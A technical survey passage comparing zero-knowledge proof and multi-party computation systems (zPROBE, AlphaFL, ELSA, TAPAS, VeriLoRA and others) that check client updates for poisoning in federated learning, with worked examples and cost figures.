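### zPROBE: a public median of group averages

In zPROBE, by Ghodsi and colleagues, the server publishes a statistic computed from many clients, and each client then proves something about its own update alone.

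1. The server divides the clients into random groups and runs secure aggregation in each. It sees every group's average in the clear.
2. For each entry, the server takes the median λ of the group averages and a threshold θ, which is a multiple of their standard deviation. It sends λ and θ to all clients, and each client proves that its entry lies within θ of λ.
3. The clients that pass take part in a final secure aggregation.

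Suppose a sixth client joins with the update 5 and the groups are (2, 4), (5, 8) and (50, 5). The group averages are 3, 6.5 and 27.5, so λ = 6.5. If θ is 10, updates between −3.5 and 16.5 pass and 50 fails.

A client must commit to its update before it learns λ. For each value x, the client holds a tag M = K + Δ·x, while the server keeps the keys K and Δ secret. To claim another value later, the client would need a different tag, which it can't compute without Δ. Only the server can check these proofs, because no one else has the keys.

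The method takes little time because the client's proof covers only a random sample of entries. With 50 clients and a model of 273,000 parameters, a client needed 0.46 seconds per round on a desktop computer, compared with 0.23 seconds for secure aggregation alone. Ghodsi and colleagues checked 15 entries, which catches a client that has altered 30 per cent of its entries 99.5 per cent of the time. A client that alters 1 per cent passes 86 per cent of the time, a weakness that Bell and colleagues criticised.

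The median of the group averages is reliable only if most groups contain no attacker. In the experiments, a quarter of the 50 clients were malicious and the clients were split into seven groups. A group of seven had only about a 13 per cent chance of containing no attacker, so nearly every average included a malicious update. The defence still brought accuracy to within 0.6 percentage points of an unattacked model on handwritten digits and within 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 photographs, probably because the attackers' updates were much further from the shifted median than the honest ones were. Attackers who tried to move the median a little in each round could be harder to stop. Smaller groups would be more likely to contain no attacker, but they would hide each client less.

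Ghodsi and colleagues argue that groups of 7 to 30 protect clients, because their attack, which adjusts a guessed image, failed to reconstruct images from groups of more than four. However, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack can handle 128 images on a suitable model, and seven clients with ten images each contribute only 70.

The server can also use the two aggregations to recover a rejected update. In the example, the group totals of 6, 13 and 55 add up to 74, and the final sum without the rejected client is 24, so the server can subtract to find the rejected update, 50. If only one client is excluded, the server obtains its entire update, even if the client is an honest hospital with unusual patients or a phone that lost its connection between the steps. The server learns only the sum of the missing updates when several clients are excluded. It can do this while following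 the protocol, so the leak falls within the semi-honest behaviour that zPROBE is meant to withstand.

### An aggregator that sees every update

In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the aggregator reads every update and proves to the clients or an outside auditor that it followed the announced rule. This suits hospitals that are willing to show the aggregator their updates but want assurance that it does not drop or change any.

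Each client scales its update to a standard length, publishes Pedersen commitments to the entries and the original length, and sends the openings to the aggregator. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates, computes each client's cosine similarity to this total, and averages the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold. It commits to a bit for each client, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and proves that the bit matches the threshold test. It then proves that the new model is the average of the accepted updates, using the bits as multipliers to remove the rejected ones. Auditors build the statement to be proved from all the signed submissions for the round, so the aggregator can't leave one out.

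Lesaignoux and colleagues first developed a more elaborate filter, FLAegis, and then replaced the parts that were hard to prove. They also avoided sorting because it requires many comparisons. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, a proof of the coordinate-wise median has to cover 100,000 sorted lists. Just checking that each list is in order takes 99 comparisons, or about 10 million across all the lists. Krum needs 4,950 pairwise distances, and therefore 495 million multiplications of secret numbers. Comparing each update with the total takes about 10 million multiplications, and the threshold test adds only a few comparisons per client, regardless of the model's size.

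A fixed threshold has to suit every round. Lesaignoux and colleagues also describe using the average similarity as the threshold, which adds little work but can exclude up to half of the clients even when all are honest. The two-cluster method finds a better dividing line, but it repeats until the line stops changing, and the number of repetitions depends on the secret data. Their accuracy tests include neither method.

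Those tests covered six attacks and three datasets, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. Compared with unattacked averaging, the fixed threshold lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, while FLAegis, the more elaborate filter, lost 1.8. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. The threshold did worst against the Min-Sum attack on handwritten characters, where it classified 81 per cent of clients correctly when 40 per cent were malicious.

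Cosine similarity cannot detect a greatly enlarged update, and the aggregator restores each accepted update to its original length before averaging. In the five-client example, all the updates are positive, so they all have similarity 1 and the update of 50 would pass. None of the six attacks relied on a greatly enlarged update. Clients already commit to the length of their updates, so one more range proof per client could enforce a norm bound.

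Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the proof times for larger models by counting operations. For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the aggregator would need 108 seconds to make the proofs and an auditor 9 seconds to check them. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the aggregator would need 30 minutes and the auditor 14 minutes. If clients might collude with the aggregator, each client must also prove that it scaled its update correctly. In the larger case, this would take each client 2.6 minutes, and checking all the clients' proofs would take another 28 minutes. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for projects such as joint training on medical scans, where collecting the data takes far longer than a round of aggregation.

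## Proving that the update came from training

A client can pass every check described so far without having trained at all. To rule this out, the server can demand proof that the update is the output of a declared training procedure, run on data to which the client committed beforehand. The public inputs are the current model w, the procedure (the architecture, loss function, step size and number of epochs, or passes over the data), a commitment to the client's dataset D, and a commitment to the update u. The client proves that it knows a dataset D that matches the commitment and satisfies

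u = Train(w, D) − w.

To check that an update came from training, the server doesn't need a reference vector, clean data or the other clients' updates, but the client has to prove every step of the training computation.

### What the circuit contains

For example, a model might have a single weight, w = 2, and predict y as w·x. The client has one example, x = 3 and y = 9, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. In the forward pass, the client computes the prediction, 6, and the error, −3. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, −3·3 = −9, and moves the weight to 2.9. A second step on the same example gives a prediction of 8.7, an error of −0.3, a gradient of −0.9 and a weight of 2.99, so the update is 0.99.

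The circuit has to reproduce all of these numbers. In the first step, the weight w is public, so only the gradient multiplies two secret values, the error and x. From the second step on, w is secret too, so the forward pass also multiplies secret values.

Training a fully connected layer takes about three multiplications per weight for each example: one in the forward pass, one in passing the error back to the previous layer, and one in computing the weight's gradient. For E epochs, |D| examples and d weights, the total is about 3·E·|D|·d. Five epochs on 500 examples with 100,000 weights therefore take about 750 million multiplications, while checking an L2 bound on the same update takes 100,000 squarings.

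Newer proof systems avoid much of this work by not proving each multiplication separately. To show that C = A·B for large matrices, a client can show that A·(B·r) = C·r for a random vector r chosen after it has committed to A, B and C. The sumcheck protocol achieves a similar saving by halving the number of terms in a sum each round, much as Bulletproofs halves an inner product. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the prover's work as proportional to the size of the matrices. But the client still has to account for every activation and gradient, and each example in each step produces new ones.

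Non-linear functions need other methods. ReLU activations require comparisons, and the client has to rescale and round its fixed-point products after each layer. Many systems handle both with lookups, in which the client proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of valid pairs.

The circuit must also check that each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and that each batch comes from the committed dataset in the declared order. Without the batch check, a client could train on one chosen example over and over.

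### Two systems for very small models

Rizzini and colleagues rate how easy each of their four client claims is to implement, from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). Training correctness gets 1, admissibility 3, data binding 4 and uniqueness 5. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the low rating for training correctness fits how existing systems work. Four of the six systems that address it rely on trusted hardware, in which a protected part of a chip runs or monitors the training and signs a report. The server then has to trust the chip's maker. One of the four, Sentinel, adds about 1.5 seconds to a client's work on the image model MobileNetV3.

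The other two systems use zero-knowledge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ZKP-FL, which Rizzini and colleagues list as zkPPFL. It splits training into identical pieces so that one small Groth16 circuit works for all of them. The client adds random noise to hide the weights passed between pieces, and further short proofs show that each piece's output is the next piece's input.

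Xing and colleagues trained a small neural network on measurements of 75 iris flowers for 1,200 iterations. Each flower in each iteration needs its own proof, which makes 90,000 proofs at 90 seconds each, or 94 days of computing. Checking them would take another 27 days. Proving the whole run at once would have needed at least 30 TiB of memory for the setup alone. A simpler model that predicts house prices took 500 proofs of 50 seconds each, about 7 hours in all. The paper's headline figure of under a minute assumes a separate processor for every proof, and even then the iris network would take 90 seconds.

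The circuit also approximates the sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), by replacing e⁻ˣ with a polynomial of degree five. At x = 1 this gives 0.7317, close to the true value of 0.7311, but at x = 3 it gives 2.86, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. Xing and colleagues chose the degree to suit the values that arose in their training. A proof shows only that the client followed the formula, so a malicious client could pick data that push x outside the range where the approximation is accurate, unless the circuit also limits x.

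*Federify* (Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2023) uses Gaussian naive Bayes instead of a neural network. This model stores the mean and variance of each feature within each class, and it assigns a new case to the class that makes its features most probable. Training only requires computing these means and variances. The circuit recomputes them from the client's batch and checks that the client encrypted the results correctly. With 15 features and batches of 500 examples, the proving key and circuit files take up 6.62 GB. Rizzini and colleagues found no reported proving time.

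Neither system commits the client to a dataset beforehand, so an attacker using Federify can invent data that produces the update it wants. Suppose it wants a feature to have mean 70 and variance 25. It can enter 250 values of 65 and 250 of 75, compute the averages correctly and get a valid proof. The same method works for any other mean and variance. Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues claim that the proofs prevent model poisoning, but this isn't true without some check on the data.

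### Larger networks, one step at a time

Researchers outside federated learning have proved training for much larger models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves each step of gradient descent and recursively combines the proofs into one short proof, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). zkDL proves the layers and steps of a network in parallel. The survey puts its proving time at tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters, while *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives under a second per batch for the same size on a graphics processor (GPU).

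The newest measurements are for LoRA, which adapts a large language model by training small added matrices, called adapters, while keeping the model's original weights fixed. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues ran a LoRA prover called VeriLoRA on a model with 13 billion parameters and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Proving one training step took 327 seconds and 45 GB of memory on an 80 GB GPU. VeriLoRA's designers had reported 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the training step.

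| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Small network, 75 iris flowers | 1.9 hours |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | under a second, or tens of seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters, adapters only | 327 seconds |

The figure for Kaizen comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*.

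LoRA's savings are limited because the forward and backward passes still run through the whole model. The client can commit to the fixed weights once and reuse the commitment. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the part of the proof that refers back to those weights took about 12 seconds at any input length, but the part that refers back to intermediate values grew from 7 seconds at 64 tokens to 68 seconds at 2,048.

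A norm proof for an update of similar size takes about as long as one of these steps. Rank-8 adapters on two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices in each of 40 layers, a typical arrangement for a model this large, have 6.6 million entries. RiseFL's approximate check took 79 seconds for a million entries, so at that rate a client would need about 9 minutes on a single laptop thread. But the client makes a norm proof only once per round, while a training proof covers every step. For 100 steps, VeriLoRA needs 9 hours on a data-centre GPU. Checking the training proof takes 14 to 31 per cent as long as making it. Even at 14 per cent, a server with ten such clients would need nearly 13 hours to check one round's proofs unless it split the work among several machines.

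Folding, which merges the proof of each step into a running proof of all the steps before it, can remove most of the server's work. According to Xia and colleagues, reported times for the VFT system are 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four 80 GB GPUs, and under 0.2 seconds to check the result. The size of the model is not reported. According to Rizzini and colleagues, the same circuit also ties the training to a committed dataset, enforces gradient clipping and includes the round's identifier, with almost no extra overhead. One proof would then cover the full predicate. A hospital or bank could buy the hardware, but a phone cannot run such a prover.

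### Proving accuracy instead

A client can prove that its model performs well instead of proving that it ran the training. It commits to the model, runs it on a test set and proves that the accuracy or loss meets a threshold. The circuit contains only forward passes, so its size doesn't depend on how long the client trained.

*VerifBFL* (2025) reports that a client needs less than 81 seconds to prove local training, but Rizzini and colleagues point out that the system in effect proves accuracy. In their comparison, VerifBFL takes 82 seconds for a small handwritten-digit classifier and ACORN's norm proof takes 3.9 seconds for a digit classifier, both on laptop processors. They also suggest that a proof of accuracy prevents free-riding since it requires some meaningful work, but this is doubtful because a client can return the current model unchanged and pass any threshold that model already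 meets.

The value of such a proof depends on who chooses the test examples. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that the global model's loss on its own data is below a threshold, so the server can judge the model without learning the exact losses. A malicious client could test on a few easy images. The proofs take 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for handwritten digits, but Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit checks only the comparison with the threshold. It doesn't run the model or compute the loss, so a client could enter a loss of zero and get a valid proof.

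If the server publishes the test set in advance, clients can train on it. Liang and colleagues solve this problem for audits of language models by having the auditor announce the loss function first and reveal the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the model's weights. Proving the loss on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking the proof took under half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, timed separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

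A federated server could use the same order, but it would need clean examples that resemble the clients' data, and fresh ones in every round, because clients can train on any the server has already revealed. It would also have to make each client prove that the model it tested is the current model plus the update it adds to the sum, and an update containing a backdoor would still pass.

### Correct training on wrong labels

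Suppose a client changes the label in the one-weight example from 9 to −9, then proves the full predicate, including the commitment to its data and every step of the training. The prediction is 6, the error is 15, the gradient is 45 and the new weight is −2.5. Every equation in the circuit holds and the proof passes, because the label is an input and no equation determines what it should be.

The proof doesn't limit the size of the update either. If the client enters x = 30 and y = 90, which fit the same rule as 3 and 9, the error is −30, the gradient is −900 and the weight jumps from 2 to 92. A client could use such inputs to produce the scaled-up updates that a norm bound excludes. The declared procedure therefore has to clip the gradients or the update, or the circuit has to check that the data are in range, for example that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

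A client that commits to its data early cannot tailor its examples to the current model. This does little to stop a backdoor attack, since an attacker can label striped cars as birds before training begins.

A commitment also lets auditors ask questions about the data later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that dataset. Auditors can then ask for the result of a function they choose. A server could ask each client how many of its examples carry each label, but the counts would not reveal that fifty of a thousand images labeled as birds show cars.

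Devices could also sign the data they record, and the circuit could check the signatures. A camera's signature would show that a picture is genuine and that the client didn't alter it. But the label usually comes from a person working for the client, and the signature doesn't cover it.

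## Running the same checks by secure multi-party computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the client runs the check itself and proves that the result is correct. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the client only splits its update into shares and sends one to each computing party. These parties, usually two servers, run the check on the shares without seeing the update.

Secure multi-party computation allows checks that no client could prove, because a client's proof can use only its own update and public values. Servers that hold shares of every update can compare the updates with one another. They can also keep a threshold or a reference vector in shares, so that an attacker can't read it and adjust a harmful update until it just passes. SLVR, a system by Choi and colleagues, uses secure multi-party computation to test updates on clients' private data.

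However, the servers have to compute everything that a prover would have told them. A prover who knows 100 values can list them in order, and the verifier needs only 99 comparisons to confirm the order. Servers that hold shares don't know the order, and sorting 100 hidden values takes them around a thousand comparisons. Clients must also trust the servers not to pool their shares, because two servers could together rebuild every update without anyone noticing.

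### A length check between two servers

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an L2 check that two servers run on shares of a client's update. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the bound is 10, the servers check whether 3² + 4² is less than 100.

The client writes each entry in binary with a fixed number of digits, then splits each digit into two bits, one for each server, whose exclusive or (XOR) is the digit. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. An entry with w digits, including one for the sign, cannot exceed 2ʷ⁻¹ in absolute value, so the format enforces an L-infinity bound without a proof from the client.

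XOR shares don't add up like ordinary numbers, so the servers convert them into additive shares. For each digit, they need a random bit b that they already hold in both kinds of shares. They publish the XOR of the digit and b. If it is 0, the digit equals b, and the servers use their additive shares of b. If it is 1, the digit equals 1 − b, and they calculate additive shares of 1 − b. For example, if the additive shares of b = 1 are 5 and −4, the shares of 1 − b are −4 and 4. The published bit reveals nothing about the digit because b is random and used only once. The servers then multiply each digit's shares by its place value and add the results to get additive shares of the entry.

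To square an entry, the servers use shares of a random number a and of its square, much like a Beaver triple. Suppose the entry 3 has the shares 8 and −5, and the servers hold shares 7 and −5 of a = 2 and shares 1 and 3 of a² = 4. They publish the difference f = 3 − 2 = 1. Since 3² = (a + f)² = a² + 2fa + f², server 1 computes 1 + 14 + 1 = 16 and server 2 computes 3 − 10 = −7, which are shares of 9. The servers square the entry 4 the same way and add the results to get shares of 25.

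To compare 25 with 100, the servers subtract and find the sign of −75, which is its top binary digit. One way to find this digit is to add the two servers' shares in binary, keeping the digits in XOR shares. Each carry takes a multiplication of secret bits, so 64-bit numbers need dozens of multiplications. But the servers need only one comparison per client, however long the update is.

The limit on single entries is meant to stop the sum of squares from wrapping around, but it doesn't with the settings in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where entries have 32 bits and arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴. If four entries are −2³¹ and the rest are zero, the squares add up to 4·2⁶² = 2⁶⁴, which wraps to 0, so the update would pass as having length zero. For updates with 100,000 entries, the servers could prevent this by limiting each entry to 24 bits.

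### Opening the result or keeping it secret

After the comparison, the servers hold XOR shares of a bit s, which is 1 if the update passes. They can publish s, add up their shares of the accepted updates and exchange the totals, as in ELSA, a 2023 two-server system.

Publishing s reveals little if the bound is public, since an honest client can check its own update before sending it. AlphaFL's bound is the mean length of all the updates in the round, which no client knows in advance. An attacker that controls two clients with updates of lengths 6 and 8, and sees the first pass and the second fail, learns that the mean lies between 6 and 8. An honest client whose update is longer than the mean would also fail publicly.

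AlphaFL therefore keeps s secret and multiplies every entry of the update by it, so that rejected updates become zeros. The servers prepare shares of a random number a, a random bit b and their product c = a·b. For an entry u, they publish e = u − a and f = s XOR b. If f = 0, then s = b and s·u = c + e·b. If f = 1, then s = 1 − b and s·u = a + e − c − e·b. For example, with u = 4, a = 2, b = 1, c = 2 and s = 1, the servers publish e = 2 and f = 0, and their shares of s·u add up to 2 + 2·1 = 4. Jiang and colleagues call this "silent select". It takes one exchange of messages and sends about half as much data as the usual method, which first converts s into additive shares and then multiplies.

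The mean is a poor bound, even if the servers keep it secret. Suppose eight honest clients have updates of length 5 and an attacker controls two more clients. One submits an update of length 1,000, which fails the check but raises the mean above 100, so the other can pass with an update of length 115. Even in a round without attackers, using the mean as the bound rejects every honest update that is longer than average. RoFL's bound of 1.5 times the median avoids both problems, but the servers would have to find the median under MPC. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of bound to other research.

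### The cost argument against MPC

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues considered MPC for EIFFeL and rejected it. The parties would have to compute

Valid(u₁)·u₁ + Valid(u₂)·u₂ + … + Valid(uₙ)·uₙ

on shares. This takes on the order of n·d multiplications, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that each generally needs a round of communication, which would make the computation prohibitively costly. Protection against malicious parties would add still more. The SNIP proofs that EIFFeL uses let the verifiers check all of a client's multiplications with one test at a random point.

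The number of rounds depends on how many multiplications must run in sequence. The products in this formula can all run in parallel, so together they take one round. In the L2 check, the share conversion and the squaring also take one round each, regardless of n and d.

The parties need these products only if the validity bits must stay secret. If they publish the bits, they can add up their shares of the valid updates. This reveals which clients failed, but EIFFeL also publishes a list of rejected clients on its bulletin board. An MPC protocol that published the validity bits of a public predicate would therefore reveal no more than EIFFeL does.

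The remaining work is evaluating the predicate. For 100 clients with 10,000 entries each, an L2 check takes a million squarings. With 64-bit numbers and two semi-honest servers, each server sends one masked number per squaring, or about 8 MB in total. In EIFFeL, each of the 100 clients handled 132 MB for updates of this size. Even the optional products take little time with two servers. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds and 4.4 MB for their silent select on one client's 273,000 entries.

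These figures leave out preprocessing, the preparation of the random numbers. For every entry of every update, AlphaFL's servers need 32 random bits in both kinds of share, a random square, and the numbers a, b and c for the silent select. They need a new set each round. If the servers don't trust each other or the clients to make these numbers, they must generate them jointly with a resource-intensive protocol.

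The overhead of MPC also depends on who runs it. EIFFeL has one server, so its clients would have to carry out the MPC. With 100 phones instead of two servers, every exchange would involve many more messages and would wait for the slowest phone. The argument that MPC has too much overhead is therefore sound for EIFFeL's setting, but it doesn't apply to two well-connected servers. Whether MPC is practical depends mostly on whether anyone can provide those servers.

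### Krum between two servers

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, use two servers to run rules that compare clients.

1. Each client sends one share of its update to each server.
2. For every pair of clients, the servers subtract shares and use Beaver triples to compute the squared distance between the two updates. Only the second server learns the distances.
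3. The second server runs Krum, or any other rule based on distances, and obtains a weight for each update, such as 1 if the rule selects it and 0 if not. It sends shares of the weights to the first server.
4. The servers multiply the updates by the secret weights, and only the first server learns the sum, which it adds to the model.

The result is exactly what the rule would give on unprotected updates. Clients take part only in the first step, so a client that loses its connection later does not disrupt the computation. BREA also computes distances from shares, but its clients do most of this work.

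The second server learns as much about the distances as BREA's server does. He and colleagues consider this leak marginal for models with many parameters. But their threat model lets a server collude with malicious clients, so two colluding clients can expose an entry of every other update, as they can in BREA.

He and colleagues also say that clients can share their updates as real numbers, without first encoding them as whole numbers. Their privacy proof assumes that a share is independent of the update, which is true only in modular arithmetic. If a client hides 3 by adding a random number between −1,000 and 1,000 and the result is 1,002, the server can infer that the entry is at least 2. An implementation should encode the updates as whole numbers modulo some number before sharing them.

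He and colleagues tested five clients with a model of 1.2 million parameters and found that the private, robust version increased the time for a training step only moderately. By their analysis, clients spend at most twice as long uploading as they would without protection. The test ran on one laptop, and the servers used Beaver triples that had already been generated. It also gives little evidence about larger groups, because five clients form only 10 pairs.

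### Prio+, ELSA and AlphaFL

Prio+ and ELSA check each update separately. Prio+ (2022) drops the SNIP proofs used in the original Prio. Instead, clients send XOR shares of each entry's binary digits, which automatically keeps entries in range, and the servers convert these into additive shares. Prio+ requires both servers to be semi-honest.

ELSA adds the L2 bound and has the clients prepare much of the randomness that the servers use. It keeps updates private even if one server is malicious, but that server can still falsify the sum. If a consistency check fails, the honest server can't tell whether the client or the other server cheated.

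AlphaFL also protects the sum from tampering. It gives every shared value x a tag α·x, where α is a secret key, and each server holds shares of the tag and the key. Suppose α = 11 and x = 3, so the tag is 33. If a malicious server adds 1 to its share of x, the value becomes 4 and the tag should be 44. To avoid detection, the server would have to add 11 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the key. At the end, the servers check the tags and stop if any is wrong.

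AlphaFL has two versions, which differ in who makes the tags for the clients' updates. In the faster one, each client knows the whole key and hands out the tags. This is safe only if no client works with a server, since the server would learn the key from the client. In the other version, the client and the servers compute the tags jointly without showing the client the key. Jiang and colleagues show that the input protocol in MP-SPDZ, a software toolkit for MPC, is secure without collusion, but that a client and a server working together can use it to calculate the honest server's part of the key.

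They timed the systems on updates of 100,000 entries.

| System | 10 clients | 40 clients | Data sent, 40 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 1.4 s | 4.0 s | 3.3 GB |
| AlphaFL, no collusion | 1.9 s | 7.2 s | 3.1 GB |
| Prio+ | 12.0 s | 23.8 s | 2.2 GB |
| AlphaFL, clients may collude with a server | 28.7 s | 111 s | 129 GB |

Across all tests, the version that assumes no collusion took 25 to 79 per cent longer than ELSA. The version that withstands collusion took 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA and sent about 40 times as much data.

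All these times exclude preprocessing. The tests used a 10 gigabit per second network with a round trip of 1 millisecond. Two servers in the same data centre might have such a connection, but two separate organisations usually would not. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the 129 GB would take about 17 minutes.

Jiang and colleagues also compared AlphaFL with RoFL, using four clients and 273,000 parameters. RoFL took 14,107 seconds, while AlphaFL took 2.9 seconds without collusion and 32.8 seconds with it. But RoFL should need only about four minutes for this setup, judging by Lycklama and colleagues' own measurements. By this estimate, AlphaFL is about 80 times faster without collusion and 7 times faster with it, excluding preprocessing.

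### Who would run the second server?

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider two non-colluding servers unrealistic for federated learning. If Meta wants to train a model on its users' data, an independent organisation would have to own the second server. Both servers would do the same amount of work, so the second organisation would need an interest in the model. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not expect companies such as Meta and Google to train a model together on their joint users. Ma and colleagues add that a company could run both servers and isolate them, but that this is "rarely realistic". Outside servers bring engineering work and operational risks, and companies that have deployed federated learning have used a single server.

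The second operator might collude even if it does not want the model, since the first could pay it. He et al. suggest deterring collusion with a large penalty. The penalty would work only if somebody could discover the collusion, and servers that pool their shares leave no trace in the protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is considering Prio for standardisation, which suggests that some organisations expect to run such servers in pairs.

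The argument from Meta's position also does not apply to a group of hospitals or banks. Two members could each run a server, and both would benefit from the model. But they would also be clients, so a malicious member could control both a server and a client, which rules out the faster version of AlphaFL.

Single-server systems also depend on parties not colluding. If more than a third of EIFFeL's clients pooled their shares with the server, they could rebuild every update. For phones, where the server's operator often controls which devices may join, this assumption isn't obviously safer than trusting a second company under contract. It probably is safer when there are many clients that know one another, such as hospitals.

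### TAPAS: a small second server

*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) addresses the objection that both servers must do the same work. Clients encrypt their updates as in Armadillo and send the encrypted updates to the first server, but send only the short key to the second. The second server adds up the keys of the accepted clients and gives the total to the first, which uses it to decrypt the sum of the updates. The second server therefore replaces Armadillo's committee of 512 clients. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that this design makes non-collusion more plausible, since an independent party could run the second server on an ordinary laptop.

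In TAPAS, each client proves in zero knowledge that its update is within a norm bound, instead of the servers checking this by MPC, so TAPAS can't compare clients or use a secret threshold. To stop a client from using different keys with the two servers, the second server recomputes the commitment to the key and sends a hash of that commitment to the first, which checks the hash against the commitment in the proof.

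Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou timed one version of TAPAS for 100 clients with 262,144 entries each.

| System | Client | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 73.4 s | 15.0 s | 16.7 s |
| ELSA | 13.8 s | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| TAPAS | 0.8 s | 10.2 s | 0.5 s |

TAPAS's speed-ups of 93 times over Prio and 17.5 times over ELSA are for the clients' work. Its first server is only about 1.5 times as fast. The comparison with ELSA's clients is also doubtful. A client's work in ELSA doesn't depend on the number of clients, but its measured time on a smaller update rose from 0.55 seconds with 10 clients to 3.1 seconds with 100, probably because the clients competed for the processors of a single test machine. With 10 clients, TAPAS was 2.8 times faster. ELSA ran without its L2 check, which slightly favoured it.

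The second server's work is light, but it grows with the update's length, contrary to the paper's claim. Its time rose from 0.16 to 0.28 to 0.52 seconds as the length doubled twice. In the version that withstands a malicious server, each client adds a second mask as long as its update, and the second server must generate the whole mask to check the commitment to it.

The second mask solves a problem that Ma and colleagues had left open for single-server systems, where binding commitments stop the simulator in the privacy proof from changing a mask afterwards. In TAPAS, the client commits to the mask but doesn't prove how it made it. Instead, the second server checks this by generating the mask from its seed. The simulator can use a secret about the public parameters to open the commitment to a different mask, so the second server makes it possible to prove privacy against a malicious first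 server.

TAPAS can also show who caused a failure. Clients sign their messages, and before the servers exchange any data about the updates, each server signs a list of the clients from which it holds valid messages. If a check later fails, both servers produce the signed messages. The fault lies with any client that signed two contradictory messages, or any server that can't produce a message from a client it listed.

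The tested version uses lattice-based proofs, which have some slack. The client divides the update into blocks, and the slack grows with the square root of the block length. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also found that the proofs in LZKSA, Lu and Lu's lattice-based system, are neither sound nor zero-knowledge. Its norm checks can wrap around, so a client can pass them with an update of any size. LZKSA's reported speed advantage over RoFL and ACORN is therefore not evidence that lattice proofs can enforce the same bound faster.

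### Committees of clients

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) replaces the server with a committee of clients, which the clients elect at random in each round. Every client sends shares of its update to the committee members, who check and combine the updates by MPC and send the result to all clients. Each client accepts the result that most members report. The protocol is secure against malicious members as long as most of the committee is honest.

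The committee in their tests has 46 members, or 60 if a tenth of the honest members may drop out. A random committee of 46 lacks an honest majority about once in 120 billion rounds if one in ten clients is malicious. If one in four is, the rate rises to about once in 4,400 rounds, which is a real danger over a long training run.

MPC among 46 clients is slow, so Franzese and colleagues move as much work as possible to the individual clients. In robust stochastic aggregation (RSA), a client reports only whether its own training moved each weight up or down, as 1 or −1. A malicious client could report false signs, but proving that the signs came from an actual update would add no protection, because the client could choose an update that produces any signs it wants. The client encodes the two permitted values as 0 and 1, and the committee only has to check on shares that every entry is one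 of them, using the same equation that range proofs use for binary digits.

They similarly adapted FLTrust, which weights each update by its cosine similarity to a trusted reference. Each client rotates its coordinates so that the reference lies along the first axis, then scales its update to length 1. If the reference is (4, 3), the update (3, 4) becomes (0.96, 0.28), and the first entry, 0.96, is the cosine similarity. The committee checks that the squares add up to 1 and that the first entry isn't negative. It then has to multiply each update by its secret first entry, and multiplying Shamir shares requires a larger committee of 121 members.

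With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, combining the updates by RSA took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. FLTrust took about 6 times as long, and centred clipping, which limits every entry to a fixed range, took about 30 times as long. But RSA needs many more rounds of training, and the other two methods reached higher accuracy in less total time. Franzese and colleagues' timings cover only the committee's final computation. The committee members must stay online for the whole round, which is easier for banks than for phones.

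### Proofs and MPC side by side

The systems check different things, so their times are for different tasks. The researchers also used different machines and networks, and several left out a large part of the work. The MPC times exclude preprocessing, except for the material that ELSA's clients supply themselves. EIFFeL's time includes messages between two distant data centres, and the published version of EIFFeL leaks small entries. The table counts only the rounds in which clients take part. Two-server systems also need exchanges between the servers, which are usually faster than rounds with clients.

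| System | Check | Trust needed for privacy | Rounds with clients | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Norm bounds | Semi-honest server | 6 | 262,000 entries: 154–157 s and 51–75 MB per client |
| ACORN-robust | Norm bounds | Semi-honest server | 9–13 | 262,144 entries: 1.35 MB per client |
| Armadillo | Norm bounds | Semi-honest server | 3 | 16,000 entries: 15 s and 0.66 MB per client |
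| EIFFeL | Any public circuit on one update | More than two thirds of clients honest | 4 | 10,000 entries, 100 clients: 20.5 s, 132 MB per client |
| He and colleagues | Rules based on distances | Two semi-honest servers that don't collude | 1 | 1.2 million entries: upload at most twice as long |
| Prio+ | Range of each entry | Two semi-honest servers that don't collude | 1 | 100,000 entries, 40 clients: 23.8 s |
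| ELSA | Norm bounds | One of two servers honest | 1 | 100,000 entries, 40 clients: 4.0 s |
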